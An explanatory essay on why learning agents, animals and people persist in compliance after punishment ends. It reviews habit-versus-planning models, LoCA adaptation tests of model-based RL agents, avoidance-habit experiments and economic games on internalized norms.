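An agent with both a model and cached values needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain uses whichever system is less uncertain about the value of an action. In their account, each system stores a probability distribution for the value rather than a single estimate, and the animal uses the value from the system whose distribution has the smaller variance.

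The planner makes better use of limited experience, because one observation immediately affects its values for every state. But its calculations are approximate, and Daw and colleagues assume that each additional step of planning adds some error. Looking up a cached value adds no such error, although new information takes longer to reach that value. Both systems' values always remain somewhat uncertain, because the world might change and old observations gradually lose relevance.

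In the simulations, the planner's value estimates were more certain than the cached values early in training. After long training, the cached value became more certain for pressing the lever, which was two steps from the food. The planner still controlled the last step, going to the food tray. It also still controlled lever pressing when there were two actions and two foods, because the animal then had less experience of each action.

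Overtrained rats keep pressing for a devalued food when they have only one lever and one food, but press less when they have two actions that earn different foods. Brain damage can also remove habitual control and leave goal-directed control, or the reverse. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habits, remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training, whereas rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex are insensitive to it even after moderate training.

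On this theory, an agent may know that the warden has left and still stay out. Its planner values entering at 1 and its cached value is −4, and if the cached value has the smaller variance, the agent acts on −4. Daw and colleagues mention that the brain could instead average the two values according to their certainty. If the planner has weight w, the average is

w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−4) = 5w − 4

The agent then enters only if w is above 0.8, which requires the planner's variance to be less than a quarter of the cached value's. After a fine of 50, w must be above 0.98. So under averaging, unlike under pure planning, the size of past fines still affects whether the agent enters after it has learned that the fines have ended.

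It is less clear which system would be in control after years of compliance. The agent has practiced staying out a great deal but has rarely entered recently. In the model, scarce experience favors the planner, and the cached value of entering becomes less certain as time passes since the last fines. An agent that has complied for years might therefore respond to news more readily than an animal overtrained to press a lever, though Daw and colleagues simulated only actions that earned food.

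*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes a model in which an agent plans when the greater accuracy is worth the extra time and effort. An agent with little to gain from the grass might therefore never reconsider. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, people planned more as a task became more complex, but relied on model-free learning when complexity and uncertainty were both high.

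The two systems might also cooperate. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* notes that a planner could train the cached values by supplying examples. Dyna, a family of artificial learners, does this by updating its values on experience simulated by its model. If such an agent corrected its model after hearing that the warden had left, 16 simulated entries would raise its cached value above 0 without any real violations.

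### The Local Change Adaptation test

Planning agents do not always respond to a change as an ideal planner would. In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) developed Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), a kind of revaluation test for artificial agents.

The agent moves around an environment with two goals at opposite ends, one worth 4 and the other 2. After it has learned to go to the better goal, the experimenters reduce that goal's reward from 4 to 1 without telling the agent. They then train it only in a small zone around the altered goal. It can leave this zone only by ending the episode, so it sees the new reward repeatedly but gets no new experience of the rest of the environment. The experiment tests whether the agent will now head for the goal worth 2 when it starts outside the zone.

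One version used a grid of 25 by 4 squares and a discount factor of 0.97. With this discount, an agent should take up to 22 extra steps to reach a goal worth twice as much, so the change at one goal reverses the best direction from most squares.

A planner that recalculated all its values chose the better goal as soon as the experimenters tested it outside the zone. It did so even when its learning rate was a tenth as large or when irrelevant information multiplied the number of states by five. Van Seijen and colleagues measure failure by LoCA regret, which adds up the further training steps an agent needs, weighted by how often it still fails to reach the better goal. The planner had a regret of 0, compared with about 39,500 for Q-learning.

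Wan and colleagues simplified the test in 2022. They call a method adaptive if its average reward from starting points throughout the environment is close to the best possible, both before the change and after training in the altered zone. They compared three planners with tabular models, which store a separate entry for every state and action. In their grid, a quarter of all moves went in a random direction.

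| Model predicts | States whose values the planner updates | Adapted? |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | Chosen at random from the whole grid | Yes |
| One step ahead | Only the agent's current state | No |
| Two steps ahead | Chosen at random from the whole grid | No |

All three had learned the original task about equally well, so their earlier performance gave no warning of the difference.

The planner that updated only its current state could correct values only inside the altered zone. Its values for the rest of the grid still reflected a reward of 4. A pasture agent of this kind could learn that the gate was safe and still estimate −4 at the far end of the lane.

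The two-step model predicted where the agent would be two steps after a given action, but the second step depended on the agent's own policy. During the original training, that policy led toward the goal worth 4, so outside the altered zone the model kept predicting that the agent would continue toward that goal, even though the agent could have turned around.

Compliance could become part of a model in the same way. Suppose an agent has turned back at the gate every morning for years. A multi-step model will predict that walking down the lane leads back home. Telling the agent that entering is safe won't change this prediction, because the prediction never included entering.

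After the change, both failed planners earned less than Sarsa(λ), a model-free learner. Sarsa(λ) kept going to the altered goal and collected a reward of 1, while the failed planners mostly moved back and forth without reaching either goal. An incomplete update may therefore leave an agent worse off than no update.

Van Seijen and colleagues found that predicting further ahead could speed up learning from scratch but make adaptation worse. When the model predicted five steps instead of one, regret for learning the second task without earlier training fell from about 43,000 to 34,500, but LoCA regret, which measures poor adaptation, rose from about 1,700 to 34,800.

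### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

In 2020, van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model. They used a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to climb a hill, with a second goal at the bottom. MuZero's regret was about 2,200 at its best setting, compared with 7,300 for the model-free method Sarsa(λ) and 0 for an ideal planner. MuZero still needed experience outside the altered zone. Van Seijen and colleagues suspected that its predictions depended too much on its old policy. Wan and colleagues later attributed part of the problem to MuZero's updating values only for states it had visited.

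PlaNet never learned the Mountain Car task, so the 2020 experiment could not show whether it would adapt. Wan and colleagues tested it again in 2022, together with DreamerV2. Both systems use neural networks to learn a model from images. In the new task, each system controlled a jointed arm and earned reward by keeping the arm's tip on one of two targets. Neither adapted when the reward was lowered.

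The agents' replay buffers were part of the problem. When the buffer kept all past experience, old records of the higher reward interfered with the new ones, and the model continued to overestimate the reward at the altered target. Performance remained poor even after the arm could start anywhere again. When the experimenters emptied the buffer at the moment of the change and refilled it with a small amount of random behavior, DreamerV2 learned the new reward correctly but forgot the rewards elsewhere, an example of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge during new training.

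Emptying the buffer is equivalent to telling the agent that something has changed, but not what. This did not help because the agent deleted correct records along with outdated ones.

### Repairs

The replay buffer with local forgetting, which deletes old records only near new ones, was designed for this problem. In 2023, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues added it to PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a version of Dyna with neural networks, and all three performed nearly as well as possible after the environment changed. On Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 records, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

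In a small grid, two large ordinary buffers also allowed near-optimal behavior for a while, when they held many records of the new reward and still had some older ones from the rest of the grid. A single test during that period would have made the agents look adaptive, but performance deteriorated again once the older records had disappeared.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the agent's model into parts. The agent groups states by their rewards and assigns a separate part to each group. In the experiments it always formed three groups, one for each of the two goals and one for all other states. When a reward looks unusual, the agent discards the old records for the affected group and retrains only that group's part of the model.

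Agents with partial models adapted much faster than agents with local forgetting, including when rewards were noisy and when the zone around the altered goal became slippery. Compared with an ordinary agent, an agent with three completely separate models used about three times as much memory and computing time, but a version that shared most of one network used about the same amount.

Both repairs had favorable conditions. The agents could explore easily at the start, and reaching a target in the arm task took only about 25 actions. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues caution that longer tasks may also require better planning. The partial models relied on rewards that divided the environment neatly into three regions.

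### Successor representations

A successor representation falls between a cached value and a one-step model. For each state, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every other state in the future, with later visits usually counting for less. The agent calculates a value by multiplying each expected number of visits by the current reward for that state and adding up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′)

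Here M(s,s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting from s, and R(s′) is the reward there. The agent can recalculate its values immediately if a reward changes, but it has to relearn the stored visit counts if the path from one state to another changes.

At the start of the one-way lane, such an agent expects one visit to the grass and one fine, for a total of 1 − 5 = −4. If someone announces that fines will be refunded, the agent changes the reward for a fine to 0, and the lane is immediately worth 1. If someone instead announces that the warden has left, the agent can correct its prediction at the gate, but its stored count for the start of the lane still includes a fine. It must relearn that count by walking down the lane.

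The table shows how many walks each learner needs before it prefers the lane to staying out, given a gain of 1, a fine of 5 and α = 0.1.

| Learner | News that fines are refunded | News that the warden has left | No news, but the warden has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Successor representation | 0 | 16 | 29 |
| Planner with a one-step model | 0 | 0 | 16 |

An agent that adapts at once to a refund may therefore still be slow to respond to the end of enforcement, so passing an ordinary revaluation test does not prove that it has a full model. Like the two-step model, a successor representation depends on the old policy. If the agent has always turned back at the gate, it expects no visits to the grass, so even a refund gives it no reason to walk down the lane.

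### From a lower reward to an ended punishment

The LoCA experiments change a reward and do not punish any agent, but what they show about how new information spreads through an agent also applies to punishment. Values that the agent does not recalculate, predictions that assume its old policy, and outdated records in a replay buffer can all hinder adaptation, whether an outcome has become better or worse.

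A planning agent must discover a change in reward before it can adapt to it. In LoCA, the agent already preferred the goal whose reward fell, so it would have discovered the change on its next visit even if the experimenters had not placed it there. An agent that has learned to avoid a fine has no reason to return. Suppose the altered goal offered grass worth 4 with a fine of 5, for a total of −1, while the other goal remained worth 2. If the fine ended, a planner placed near the grass would discover the reward of 4 and could change its route from everywhere else. If nobody placed it there, it would keep going to the other goal. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues say that LoCA does not measure exploration.

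Partial models would not solve this problem either, since a compliant agent never receives the unusual reward it would need to detect the change.

Long compliance may also damage the agent's model of its environment. Before the change, LoCA agents start from all over the environment, so they learn about every part of it. A compliant agent mostly sees the places it is allowed to go. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that a neural network's predictions get worse away from the agent's usual path. By the time someone tells such an agent that the warden has left, it may no longer predict correctly how to reach the pasture or what it would find there.

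## Whether a habit stores values or only repetition

Suppose an agent hears that the warden has left, believes it, still wants the grass, and stays out anyway. Daw and colleagues' theory would explain this with a cached value. But in a simpler sense of the word, a "habit" is a response that an agent makes in a familiar situation because it has made it there many times before. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, equate habits with model-free values for the purposes of their experiments, but note that other researchers dispute this.

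### A learning rule without rewards

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that habits contain no values at all. In their model, an action grows stronger each time the agent takes it, whatever follows. The agent stores a strength H, between 0 and 1, for each action in each state. When it takes action a, the strength of a moves toward 1, and the strength of every other available action b moves toward 0:

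H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α_H [1 − H(s,a)]

H(s,b) ← H(s,b) + α_H [0 − H(s,b)]

The one-step Q-update, Q ← Q + α(r − Q), has the same form, with the reward r in place of the 1 or 0.

Under the habit rule, a fined entry strengthens entering exactly as much as an unfined one, so the rule cannot teach an agent to stay out. Some other process that responds to fines has to keep the agent out until staying out becomes a habit. From then on, each morning outside the pasture strengthens that habit, even after the warden has left.

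Suppose α_H is 0.01, both habit strengths start at 0, and the agent stays out every day until it learns that the warden has gone. Its planner then values entering at 1 and staying out at 0. The agent adds four times each action's habit strength to that action's value, then chooses by softmax with β = 1. Without a habit, it would enter on 73% of mornings. The table compares this agent with a Q-learner that had already settled on an estimate of −4 and cannot use the information that the warden has gone.

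| Days of compliance before the news | Habit strength of staying out | Planner with a habit enters | Q-learner enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 65% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 18% | 1.8% |
| 300 | 0.95 | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 4.7% | 1.8% |

Further days of compliance make the habit-based agent more persistent, though each day adds less as the habit approaches full strength. They have no effect on the Q-learner. The size of the fine, however, affects only the Q-learner. With α at 0.1, it needs 16 forced entries before it prefers to enter after a fine of 5, and 38 after a fine of 50. An agent with a full-strength habit needs 47 whatever the fine was.

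Longer enforcement can make a learner with cached values more persistent too, if it is still fined occasionally or explores less over time. The two theories make clearly different predictions only about the effect of days without fines when exploration is held constant. If unused values also decay, those days should weaken compliance.

### Evidence that repetition has an effect of its own

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, Collins (2025) reanalyzed seven datasets from 594 people. In most of the datasets, participants learned by trial and error which of three actions was correct for each picture. With only two pictures, they could remember what had failed and avoid it. With six pictures, their mistakes no longer seemed to depend on which wrong action they had already tried, in four of the five datasets that included six. Late in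 learning, participants in two datasets tended to repeat their earlier mistakes.

The best-fitting model combined a fast, limited working memory with a slow process that strengthened whatever the person had just done, right or wrong. A slow process that tracked rewards should instead become less likely to repeat an error. In simulations, the slow process performed at chance by itself, but with working memory it came to favor good actions because memory made the person choose them more often. An observer could easily mistake this preference for reward learning.

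The brain may have a signal for this kind of learning. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mice moved, and the rise shrank as they learned which movement went with each sound. The rise grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the sound, but dopamine there did not respond to rewards that were larger or smaller than expected. Stimulating dopamine there during a movement biased the mice toward repeating that movement. The bracket in the habit rule requires this kind of error, which measures how unexpected an action was rather than how well it turned out.

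Both studies used rewards. A wrong answer in Collins's task earned nothing but carried no penalty, so the results leave open whether repetition could outweigh a penalty.

Morris and Cushman tested another alternative to cached values, in which a planner chooses a whole sequence of actions and carries it out without reconsidering each step. In two experiments, they found that people planned with such sequences but also used model-free values for single actions. A pasture agent could have a similar routine. If it chooses "walk past the gate to the open field" as a unit, it may walk past even when it can see that the gate is unguarded.

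### Avoidance habits in rats

Active avoidance is harder to test for habit than lever pressing for food, because successful avoidance produces no obvious outcome to devalue. Sears, Andrade and colleagues (2024) added one in *Devaluation of response-produced safety signals reveals circuits for goal-directed versus habitual avoidance*. Rats learned to cross a two-chamber box at a warning sound, and each crossing produced a tone, which became a safety signal. In a different box, the experimenters then paired the tone with shocks for some rats and gave others tones and shocks at separate times. Finally, all the rats heard the warning sound 15 times in the original box, with no tones or shocks.

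Moderately trained male rats crossed much less if the tone had been paired with shock. The same pairing did not reduce crossing in rats whose crossings had produced a different signal, so it had not simply made the animals too frightened to move. Overtrained males kept crossing whether or not the tone had been paired with shock.

Female rats kept crossing after either amount of training, but this may not mean that they form habits sooner. The experimenters had devalued the tone by pairing it with shocks in a separate box, and the devaluation did not carry over to the avoidance box, where they tested the rats. Overtrained females froze 53% of the time when they heard the tone in the separate box, and only 5% of the time in the avoidance box.

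Sears and colleagues also silenced parts of the striatum in male rats. Silencing the posterior dorsomedial part reduced avoidance after moderate training but not after overtraining. Silencing the dorsolateral part reduced overtrained avoidance only in rats whose tone predicted shock. Apparently the overtrained rats still had a goal-directed system that could take over when the habit system failed, and this goal-directed system stopped producing crossings once the outcome of crossing was unpleasant.

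In Anthony Dickinson and colleagues' dual-system account of avoidance, an animal responds partly because it expects the response to prevent a shock, and partly from a habit that safety signals reinforce. In *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, rats pressed a lever to avoid shocks, and each press produced a safety signal. The experimenters then paired the signal with morphine for one group to change the signal's value, and gave another group the signal and morphine unpaired. The two groups pressed at the same rate when presses produced no signal, and differed only after presses produced it again.

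A cached value would change in this way after the animal experiences the new outcome. Pure repetition explains the result less well, because a signal that an outcome was better or worse should not directly affect a habit that ignores outcomes. Insensitivity after overtraining fits both theories, since neither a cached value nor a repetition strength contains information about the tone.

The best support for the repetition account of avoidance comes from *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*. Male rats trained for 8 or 20 days avoided a shock about equally well. After response prevention, in which the avoidance response was blocked, 37% of the 8-day group still avoided, compared with 75% of the 20-day group. However, the 20-day rats were also more anxious and took longer to learn during the blocked sessions that the tone was now harmless. Longer blocked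 sessions prevented the harmful effects of overtraining. The extra training may therefore have made the fear harder to extinguish as well as strengthening the response.

### Avoidance habits in people

Claire Gillan and colleagues developed a similar test to study obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition in which people feel driven to repeat acts such as washing or checking. In the procedure described in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Gillan and Robbins, 2014), participants learn to prevent a shock to either wrist by responding correctly to a warning picture. The experimenters then disconnect the electrodes from one wrist and see whether participants still respond to the warning for that side.

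In the pasture example, this is like announcing that the warden has left, not that fines will be refunded. Someone who doubts the announcement has a good reason to keep complying, so the experimenters also need to ask participants what they expect.

*Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014) compared 25 patients with 25 other people. Before overtraining, both groups could withhold unnecessary responses. Afterwards, the patients made more of them than the other group, although they did not rate a shock as more likely. According to *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders*, many patients contradicted their own ratings by explaining their responses with statements like "I thought I might still be shocked". Gillan and Robbins suggest that compulsive behavior may cause such beliefs, rather than result from them, as people try to make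 sense of what they have done. A compliant agent's stated reason for complying could be wrong in the same way.

*Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* repeated the test with 37 patients and 33 comparison participants, using 40 training trials per picture. Fifteen patients responded at least once to the warning for the disconnected side, and they had more activity in the caudate than the other patients. Goal-directed control depends on the caudate, so the researchers suspected a problem with that control rather than unusually strong habits. In another experiment that Gillan and Robbins describe, patients made less use of anticipated regret when choosing between gambles, even though the task had no repeated response that could become a habit.

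If overtraining creates avoidance habits, it should also do so in healthy people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through overtraining, two of them in avoidance tasks. In the first avoidance experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid shocks, with either 2 or 33 training trials for each warning signal. When the experimenters disconnected one wrist from the shock device, responses for that side fell by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 2 for the other side. The amount of training made no statistically significant difference.

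The second experiment used unpleasant noises and 72 participants, who had 4, 48 or 96 trials with each warning. Responses for the disconnected ear fell by an average of 79 points. If anything, the group with the most training adjusted better than the group with 48 trials. The statistical evidence was too weak to show that the amount of training has no effect, and 96 trials is very little compared with a daily routine followed for years. But the results make it harder to treat needless avoidance as a sign of overtraining.

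Sallie, Casero and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, ran a version of the test online and analyzed data from 443 adults. They turned one unpleasant sound down to 15% volume instead of removing it. Participants responded more to the cue for that sound than to a cue for silence, and those who did so more often also reported a stronger urge to respond. The quieter sound was still a scream, so some participants may have thought avoiding it was worth a key press.

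Other measures do not point clearly to a model-free system either. *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance of goal-directed and habitual behaviours in obsessive-compulsive disorder* used a two-step choice task like the one Gillan and colleagues used to measure planning. It found more habitual learning in patients from rewards, but not from monetary losses. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, people with lower working memory capacity scored as more model-free on such a task, with a correlation of 0.41. An apparently strong model-free system may therefore partly reflect poor memory for the information needed to plan.

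### Goals that outlast their use

Persistence can also come from planning. Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022), in *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, asked 192 people to choose between two actions, each of which could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. On each of the 160 trials, either a gold circle earned a point or a black circle cost one, and the other color had no effect. The screen showed the current goal throughout each decision.

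The probability of each circle changed gradually, so participants had to keep learning what each action produced. After every choice, they saw what the other action would have produced, so they did not need to explore. Even when only gold circles counted, participants often avoided the action that had recently produced a black circle. They pursued an irrelevant avoidance goal more than an irrelevant reward goal.

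A cached value cannot fully explain this pattern, because participants also learned from black circles that carried no penalty when they appeared. They used current knowledge of what their actions led to, but to pursue an outdated goal. Sharp and colleagues tested whether participants had just forgotten the current goal on some trials, but a model with such lapses fit the choices less well.

A pasture agent with this kind of persistence would avoid the warden even after someone had convinced it that all fines would be refunded. If the warden then moved from pasture A to pasture B, the agent would start avoiding B and go back to grazing at A. An agent with a habit of staying out of A would continue to stay out of A and would not start avoiding B, at least at first.

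In the experiment, the goals kept switching, so a black circle could lose people a point again on the next trial. Keeping both goals active saved effort. In simulations, an agent that always avoided black circles escaped as many penalties as a full planner but earned fewer rewards. People might abandon the goal more readily if they knew that the punishment had ended permanently.

### Automatic responses that use a model

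Another reason to link habits with model-free learning is that both seem automatic, while planning seems deliberate. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, challenge this link in three experiments with 2,572 participants.

In an earlier study, people learned that choosing one fictional group led to one shape and then a gain of points, while choosing another group led to a different shape and a loss. The experimenters then swapped the outcomes of the shapes without showing the groups again. Participants could work out which group would now earn points, but their automatic preference, measured by how quickly they sorted words and names, did not change. The preference appeared to reflect a cached value that had not been updated after the swap.

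Melnikoff and Kurdi suspected that participants had come to see the first group as morally better, and had no reason to change their minds when the shapes changed without the group's knowledge. Their first experiment supported this explanation. When they redesigned the task to prevent such judgments, automatic preferences did respond to the new information, on two measures. An agent's immediate reaction to the pasture gate could therefore change as soon as it learned that the warden had gone. However, these experiments measured evaluations, and a person may like an option more without choosing it more often.

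### What persistence can show

Persistence alone is poor evidence for a model-free system. It is evidence against planning only if the agent has accepted the news, no longer pursues the old goal, and prefers the grass. Even then, the cause could be a cached value, a repetition strength, or a routine that the agent runs as a unit, and weak planning may explain why any of these controls behavior.

The designer of an artificial Q-learner knows that it stores values. To find out whether an animal or a person does, an experimenter would have to vary the severity of past punishment and the number of compliant days separately. If severity affects how long the habit lasts when the number of days is the same, the learner has stored something about value. If additional days without punishment make the habit last longer, repetition has had an effect of its own. The avoidance experiments above varied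 the amount of training but not the severity of the punishment, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

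## Telling slow unlearning from an internalized norm, with evidence from people

People often keep to a rule when they know nobody can punish them for breaking it. They tip in restaurants far from home and give money to strangers in anonymous experiments. In the dictator game, for example, one person divides a sum with another who has no say. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand, 2018), 168 people played this game. Of these, 70% gave something, and the average gift was about a quarter of the sum.

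An expected fine is a poor explanation for these gifts, because the players knew that nobody could fine them. Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman have used reinforcement learning to distinguish other possible reasons people follow norms, the rules that members of a group expect one another to keep. Learning that no sanction will follow changes a person's predictions, but not the cached value of breaking the norm or the reward function, either of which could keep the person compliant.

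### Shallow and deep persistence

Morris and Cushman distinguish slow unlearning from an internalized norm by whether the behavior persists after long experience. Cached values explain shallow persistence, which fades as the person learns that violations go unpunished. Deep persistence survives that experience, and they take it as a sign that the norm has changed the reward function.

In the pasture, an agent with a cached value of −4 for entering needs 16 unfined entries before it prefers to go in, if α is 0.1. Another agent has internalized the rule, so trespassing itself reduces its reward by 5. Each unfined entry gives this agent 1 − 5 = −4, which matches its estimate. With no prediction error to learn from, its estimate is still −4 after a thousand entries.

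The experience may have to be very long. A learner that stores the plain average of all its rewards needs 4,901 unfined entries to outweigh 100 fines of 50. An observer who stopped after a thousand would call this persistence deep, although the learner's reward function had never changed. Inferring internalization from deep persistence therefore requires some idea of how fast the same person unlearns other things. The opposite mistake is also possible, since whatever process changed the reward function might later change it back, and a norm the person had internalized would then seem shallow.

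In Morris and Cushman's framework, a norm can also remove the forbidden act from the set of actions a person considers, so the person complies without weighing whether to. Morris and Cushman note that nobody yet knows which kinds of experience would lead the person to consider the act again.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose three agents choose by softmax with β = 1. One expects a fine of 5, one has a cached value of −4, and one has internalized a penalty of 5. Each enters the pasture on 1.8% of mornings, so each has about a 16% chance of going 100 days without a violation. Observing 100 days of perfect compliance therefore doesn't change the relative odds of the three explanations.

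The agents begin to differ only once they have broken the rule. After eight unfined entries, the agent with the cached value enters on 24% of mornings, while the agent that has internalized the rule still enters on 1.8%. If the warden used to fine every entry, an agent that reasons about the warden may change its behavior after a single unfined entry. It is therefore more useful to measure experience by the number of unpunished violations than by years of compliance, which can include none.

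### Five tests

An experimenter can intervene instead of waiting for violations. The table gives the predictions for an agent that has stayed out of the pasture for years and believes what it is told. "Repetition" stands for a planner with a strong value-free habit of staying out.

| Test | Expected sanction | Cached value | Repetition | Internalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce that enforcement has ended | Enters at once | Stays out | Mostly stays out | Stays out |
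| Force unpunished violations | Enters after a few, or more if fines were rare | Enters after a number that grows with the size of past fines | Enters after a number that grows with the days of compliance | Stays out |
| Announce a larger gain from violating | Enters once the gain exceeds the expected fine | Stays out until it has tried the larger gain | Enters more often once the gain outweighs the habit | Enters once the gain exceeds the cost it attaches to violating |
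| Move the agent to a new situation | Enters if it expects no warden there | Enters unless the place resembles the old one | Enters unless the place sets off the old routine | Stays out wherever it thinks the rule applies |
| Wait, with the agent away from the pasture | May enter if it thinks that wardens come and go | Stays out, unless unused values fade | Stays out, unless the habit fades | Stays out |

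Announcing that punishment has ended identifies the agents that complied only out of fear of it, while forcing agents to break the rule shows which have internalized it. An experimenter who used both tests would still have to separate the effects of cached values from those of repetition.

A person whom the experimenter pushes through the gate may not feel that they have broken a rule, so a forced violation may teach them little about how it would feel to break one by choice. Giving people the same free choice many times avoids this problem, but those who never break the rule then learn nothing.

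A larger gain for breaking the rule can show how much weight an agent gives it. If an agent has internalized a penalty of 3, it will enter when the grass is worth more than 3. However, some people say they would not trade certain values for any amount of money. They would ignore the larger gain, as an agent with a cached value does, so this test is also not enough by itself.

Most experiments on people combine two of the tests. The experimenters remove an incentive, make sure participants know it is gone, and then have them play a different game.

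### Generosity after cooperation has paid

Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, had 96 people play a series of prisoner's dilemmas. Each player earned 4 units a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. A player who defected while the other cooperated earned 5 units in one group and 6 in the other.

The groups differed mainly in how long each pair stayed together. After every round, the chance of another round with the same partner was seven in eight in one group and one in eight in the other. If the partner answered a defection by defecting for the rest of the game, a player in the long games could expect about 12 units from defecting at once and 32 from cooperating. In the short games, the player could then expect about 6.1 from defecting and 4.6 from cooperating. The sanction of retaliation therefore made defection unprofitable only in the long games.

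Everyone then played several anonymous games, each only once, in which retaliation was impossible. In the dictator game, people from the long games gave 22.7% of their money, compared with 9.5% for those from the short games. In another game, they decided how much to return to a partner who had trusted them with money. People from the long games returned an average of 33.7%, compared with 22.1% for those from the short games.

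People who had played the long games expected more generosity from others. When asked how much people return after an act of trust, they guessed 48 units on average, and the other group guessed 33. These expectations don't directly explain why they gave more as dictators, because the recipient makes no choice for the dictator to predict. But they might have given more because they thought the recipient was kind, or because they wanted to repay the partners who had treated them well. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the experiment online with 237 people and told the dictators that the recipient had not taken part in the earlier games. Those who had played the long games still gave more, 27.4% against 16.5%.

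They conclude that the earlier games probably changed people's preferences, meaning that some internalization took place. Another result makes this less certain. At the end, participants solved three short problems with tempting wrong answers, a common measure of whether people stop to think. Among the 65 who got at least one wrong, those from the long games were clearly more generous. Among the 31 who got them all right, the two groups did not differ reliably. A planner also uses its reward function, so a changed reward function should have made careful thinkers more generous too. The pattern fits better with a stored value or a rule of thumb that deliberation can override, although 31 people are too few to rule out an effect.

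Peysakhovich and Rand did not tell participants the results of any of the later games until all of those games were over. Because participants could not learn from the result of one decision before making the next, the experiment cannot distinguish shallow persistence from deep persistence. It also had no group that skipped the first stage, so we can't tell whether the long games made people more generous or the short games made them less so.

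### How quickly the effect wears off

Arechar and colleagues used the same continuation probabilities but had everyone play 25 rounds of long games and 25 rounds of short ones, in either order. When people moved from long games to short ones, cooperation dropped only from 48% in the last long round to 40% in the first short one, then declined further as they played on. When people moved from short games to long ones, cooperation jumped from 18% to 55% in a single round.

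The 40% may not be a habit left over from the long games, because people who began the session with short games cooperated about as often in their first round, before they had played any long games. They may have brought the habit from everyday life, where most dealings are with people one will meet again. People who played the long games first also ended up cooperating less in the short games than people who played the short games first. Perhaps the contrast made it obvious that cooperation was no longer worthwhile.

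All participants played the dictator game both before and after these rounds. Average giving fell from about 25 units to about 19, whichever kind of game they had played last. If recent experience with cooperation makes people generous, those who had just finished the long games should have given more. The result suggests that 25 rounds of rewarded cooperation have little effect on dictator giving in people who have also had 25 rounds of the opposite, though this isn't a strict replication of *Habits of Virtue*, since the two orders gave everyone the same total experience.

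### Taking away a fine

Retaliation by a partner differs from a fine imposed by an authority. In *From Good Institutions to Good Norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2016) studied formal institutions and found that, among 707 people, those who lived with better ones gave more in a dictator game. This correlation could arise because generous people build better institutions. But in an experiment, people who had played a group game with centralized punishment also gave more afterwards than people who had played the game without it.

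Participants in the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues did not become more willing to punish others for selfishness. Peysakhovich and Rand had found in a second experiment, with 122 people, that experience with long games did increase such punishment. They define an internalized norm partly by the anger people feel when others break it. By that definition, Stagnaro and colleagues' participants had picked up a tendency to give without internalizing the whole norm.

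The experiment in *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2018) is the closest to the case of the departing warden. Forty-six people each played about 20 prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner every time. Before each game, the computer randomly decided whether to fine players 10 for every defection in that game. In each round, two cooperators earned 40 each and two defectors earned 35 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 12.

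After each round, there was a 75% chance of another. If a player's partner would respond to any defection by defecting from then on, the player could expect to earn 160 units by always cooperating. Always defecting would earn an expected 165 units without the fine and 125 with it, so cooperation was the better choice only when the fine applied.

The table shows how often players cooperated in the first round of a game, depending on whether a fine applied in that game and in the one before.

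| | No fine now, none before | No fine now, fine before | Fine now, none before | Fine now, fine before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early games | 25% | 23% | 54% | 38% |
| Late games | 14% | 17% | 41% | 52% |

In the late games, a fine in the previous game raised cooperation by about 5 percentage points overall. Where the fine had just ended, the rise was only from 14% to 17%. Galbiati and colleagues attribute the overall rise to a direct effect on the person who faced the fine and an indirect effect through that person's partners, but their estimates support only the indirect effect. Once they control for whether the previous partner cooperated, the direct effect of a past fine shrinks to 1.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A cooperative previous partner adds about 13 points.

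They explain this by a kind of reciprocity in which people who have been treated kindly are kinder to the next person they meet. This effect can spread, since a player cooperated about 5 points more often if their last partner had faced a fine in the game before they met, because that partner was more likely to have cooperated. Compliance in a group could therefore outlast enforcement even if no individual stored anything about the fines. An experimenter who applies the five tests to one person at a time would miss this possibility.

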